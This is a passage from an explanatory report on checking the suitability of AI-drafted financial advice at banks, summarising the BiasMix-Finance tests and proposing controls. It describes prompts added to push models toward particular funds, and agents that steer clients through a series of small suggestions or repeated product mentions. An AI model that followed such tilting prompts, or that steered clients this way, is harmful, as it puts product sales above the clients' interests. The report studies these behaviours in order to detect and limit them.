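Models also differ when they know little about the client. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT tended toward a moderately aggressive profile, Llama toward a more cautious one, and Gemini toward a consistent, moderately risky one. These tendencies may change with each version, but they are a good reason to stop an insight when the client's risk tolerance is missing, because the client's portfolio could otherwise depend on which company's model the bank uses.

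### What BiasMix-Finance tested

A bank can also set limits on the portfolio itself and have software correct any draft that exceeds them. *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 exchange-traded funds and three types of client.

| Limit | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly volatility (how much returns vary) | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Average yearly fee | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
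| Largest single fund | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Largest sector | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Concentration | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The concentration figure is the sum of the squares of each fund's share of the portfolio. A portfolio with everything in one fund scores 1, and a conservative portfolio needs at least nine funds to get below 0.12. Kukreja and colleagues chose these limits as plausible examples and did not take them from any country's rules.

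Each request included an added prompt to tilt the advice. The eight prompts favoured technology, energy, gold, small companies, emerging markets or US investments, encouraged the model to stick with a default bond fund, or led it to neglect fees. Some were blunt, such as "Strongly prefer VGT" (a technology fund). The test therefore measures what happens when someone pushes a model toward a product, as a client or a sales campaign might, rather than how biased the models are without such a prompt.

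The table gives the number of drafts, out of 21 per setting, that broke at least one limit before repair, with the median correction in brackets. In the critique setting, the model reviewed its own draft before answering. In the last setting, it wrote five drafts and software kept the one that broke the limits least.

| Model | Direct answer | Critique | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 (0.048) | 13 (0.028) | 10 (0.000) |
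| GPT-5 nano | 17 (0.110) | 17 (0.121) | 13 (0.072) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 (0.119) | 12 (0.029) | 11 (0.028) |

Overall, 67% of drafts broke a limit. When the models answered directly, Gemini broke limits most often but had the smallest median correction, so the frequency of a model's violations is a poor guide to their size. All three models are small or old, and with 21 cases per setting, most differences between them could be due to chance.

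Every conservative draft broke a limit, partly because the limits were tight. One draft put 100% in a broad US bond fund, which broke the 25% limit for a single fund, though such a fund holds thousands of bonds and many advisers would consider it cautious. A high violation rate can therefore mean that the limits are badly chosen.

After repair, no portfolio broke a limit. The repair software is designed to achieve this, so the result shows that the calculation works but is little evidence of whether the portfolios suited anyone. The median correction across all tests, including the third of drafts that needed none, was 0.066, equivalent to moving about 4.7% of the portfolio from one fund to another. Conservative drafts needed corrections of roughly 0.22 to 0.46, equivalent to moving 16% to 33% of the portfolio.

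### Repairing a 70/20/10 portfolio

The repair step finds the permitted allocation closest to the draft. Suppose an agent drafts 70% shares, 20% bonds and 10% cash for a client whose limit on shares is 50%. If *s*, *b* and *c* are the new percentages of shares, bonds and cash, the software minimises

(s − 70)² + (b − 20)² + (c − 10)²

subject to s + b + c = 100 and s ≤ 50, with no negative percentages.

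Shares have to fall by at least 20 points, so the closest allocation puts them at 50%. Those 20 points go to bonds and cash. If bonds get x of them, cash gets 20 − x, and x² + (20 − x)² is smallest when x is 10. The result is 50% shares, 30% bonds and 20% cash.

| Shares/bonds/cash | How the 20 points were moved | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | Equally to bonds and cash | 24.5 |
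| 50/33.3/16.7 | In the draft's two-to-one ratio | 24.9 |
| 50/40/10 | All to bonds | 28.3 |

Kukreja and colleagues' software also gives a slight preference to less volatile portfolios, so its answer could differ a little from pure least squares.

The repaired portfolio meets the limit, but the equal split isn't based on the client's needs, because least squares treats a percentage point of cash the same as one of bonds. If the client has S$1 million and must pay S$400,000 for a house in six months, she would have only S$200,000 in cash. She would have to sell bonds or shares to raise the rest, at the market price at the time. Requiring at least 40% cash would produce a portfolio of 50% shares, 10% bonds and 40% cash. This covers the house payment, but it takes the extra cash from bonds and leaves shares at the maximum.

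Keeping the repair close to the draft is sensible when the draft was sound but slightly exceeded a limit. If the draft was biased, though, the repair preserves as much of the bias as the limits allow. One model told to favour technology put 45% of an aggressive client's portfolio in the technology fund, the maximum the single-fund limit permits. A bank should therefore have a person examine large corrections, and investigate repeated small corrections in the same direction.

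The written rationale also has to change. In BiasMix-Finance, the model writes its explanation along with the draft, and the repair changes only the percentages. The client could receive a 50/30/20 portfolio with a paragraph explaining why 70% in shares suits her. Replacing "70%" with "50%" would not fix this, because the reasons given were for 70%. The agent should write a new explanation from the final allocation that mentions the limit, and the bank should check it again. If the limit is the only honest reason for the repaired portfolio, someone should reconsider the recommendation.

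### An inherited S$12 million

A suitability limit is reliable only if the figures it uses are accurate. Suppose the bank limits any single product to 10% of a client's wealth, and the second agent suggests a product costing S$1 million to a client who kept all the proceeds of the company sale and owns nothing else.

| | Using the agent's figure | Using the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Client's wealth | S$12 million | S$4.8 million |
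| Share taken by a S$1 million product | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| Most the 10% limit permits | S$1.2 million | S$480,000 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The limit works as intended but approves a product more than twice as large as it should. If the client has since spent S$2.8 million on a house and has S$2 million left to invest, the product would take half of that money.

Automatic repair can make this look even more legitimate. If the agent suggested a S$1.5 million product, the software would reduce it to S$1.2 million, which is 25% of the client's true wealth. The log would then show that the bank had found and corrected a problem.

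The suitability check must be as independent of the first agent's report as claim verification is. When someone corrects the client record, the bank should recheck every insight that used the old figure and tell the adviser about any that now fail.

### Approved content and missing alternatives

A bank can restrict an agent to approved content, as in SAFR's client-engagement use case. This keeps out invented products and promises of guaranteed returns, but the approval usually covers the text, not who receives it. An accurate article about a ten-year bond fund may be suitable for most clients but not for one who will need the money in a few months.

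Approved content can also leave out the best option. A client with a high-interest loan might do better to repay it than to buy any fund, but an agent whose library contains only the bank's products cannot suggest this. Every sentence in the insight could be true, so to catch the omission, the check needs a list of reasonable alternatives for each kind of decision, including repaying debt, keeping cash and doing nothing. The US best-interest standard similarly requires brokers to consider reasonably available alternatives.

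The agent's recommendation may also depend on factors unrelated to the client. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models favoured particular financial products and chose differently when the options were reordered. A bank can test for order effects by shuffling the product list and running the agent again. If the recommended fund changes, the draft isn't ready to send.

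### Twelve small suggestions

An agent can change a client's portfolio substantially through a series of small suggestions. Suppose a client has 40% of their portfolio in shares, and each week the agent suggests moving another two percentage points from cash into shares. If the rule is to escalate only suggestions that move more than five points, none of these is escalated. After following them for 12 weeks, the client has 64% in shares.

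A 50% limit on shares in the resulting portfolio would stop the sixth suggestion, which would raise shares to 52%, but only if the bank's record of holdings is up to date. If the bank updates the record only once a quarter, each suggestion appears to raise shares from 40% to 42%, and all 12 pass again.

The bank needs to keep a running total for each client and compare it with the portfolio at the last full suitability review. Regulation Best Interest requires something similar of US brokers, who must have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended transactions is not excessive when taken together. As Mondaq's *FCA PS25/22—FCA's New Targeted Support Regime Snapshot* explains, UK targeted support is a one-off service with no ongoing suitability assessment, so it fits poorly with repeated steering.

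An agent can steer a client without suggesting a transaction. If it mentions the bank's technology fund in ten insights over ten weeks, each insight may count as information, but together they amount to a sales campaign. A check could count how often each product appears in a client's insights and compare that with the count for suitable competing products.

*ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, scores whole conversations instead of single answers. An adviser gets no credit for a conversation if it contains a serious breach, such as urging a conservative client to borrow to invest or contradicting a cash need the client has stated. This can catch a suggestion that conflicts with something the client mentioned much earlier. But small suggestions spread over separate conversations could each fall short of a serious breach, so a bank would have to check the client's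 whole history in the same way.

### A trial with advisers

The dispute over internal insights depends on whether bad drafts change what advisers recommend. Researchers could test this by giving advisers from several firms realistic client files, each randomly assigned to one of four groups. Files in the first group would come with no insight, those in the second with a suitable one, those in the third with an unsuitable one, and those in the fourth with the same unsuitable one after a suitability check that could stop or annotate it. Independent experts who had not seen the insights would judge the final recommendations.

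If advisers in the third group made no more unsuitable recommendations than those in the first, firms could treat these insights as internal material and check only what clients receive. If the third group made many more but the fourth did not, firms should check the draft before the adviser sees it. If the third and fourth groups did equally badly, the check would need improving. The researchers would need at least about 430 files in each group to detect a rise in unsuitable recommendations from 5% to 10%.

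Those running the trial should report results separately for reminders, market commentary, product suggestions and whole portfolios, since the results probably differ. The trial should also include some insights with outdated facts or errors carried over from earlier steps, because an adviser who rejects an absurd product may still accept a reasonable one in an amount based on incorrect information about the client's wealth.

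To detect gradual steering, which a one-day experiment would miss, firms could replay a year of insights for each client, add up the suggested changes, and compare the total with the client's recorded, dated goals and limits. They could also count how many clients acted on each type of insight within, say, 90 days. If clients rarely trade after market commentary but often trade after a product mention, the product mention needs a suitability check, even if lawyers classify both as information.
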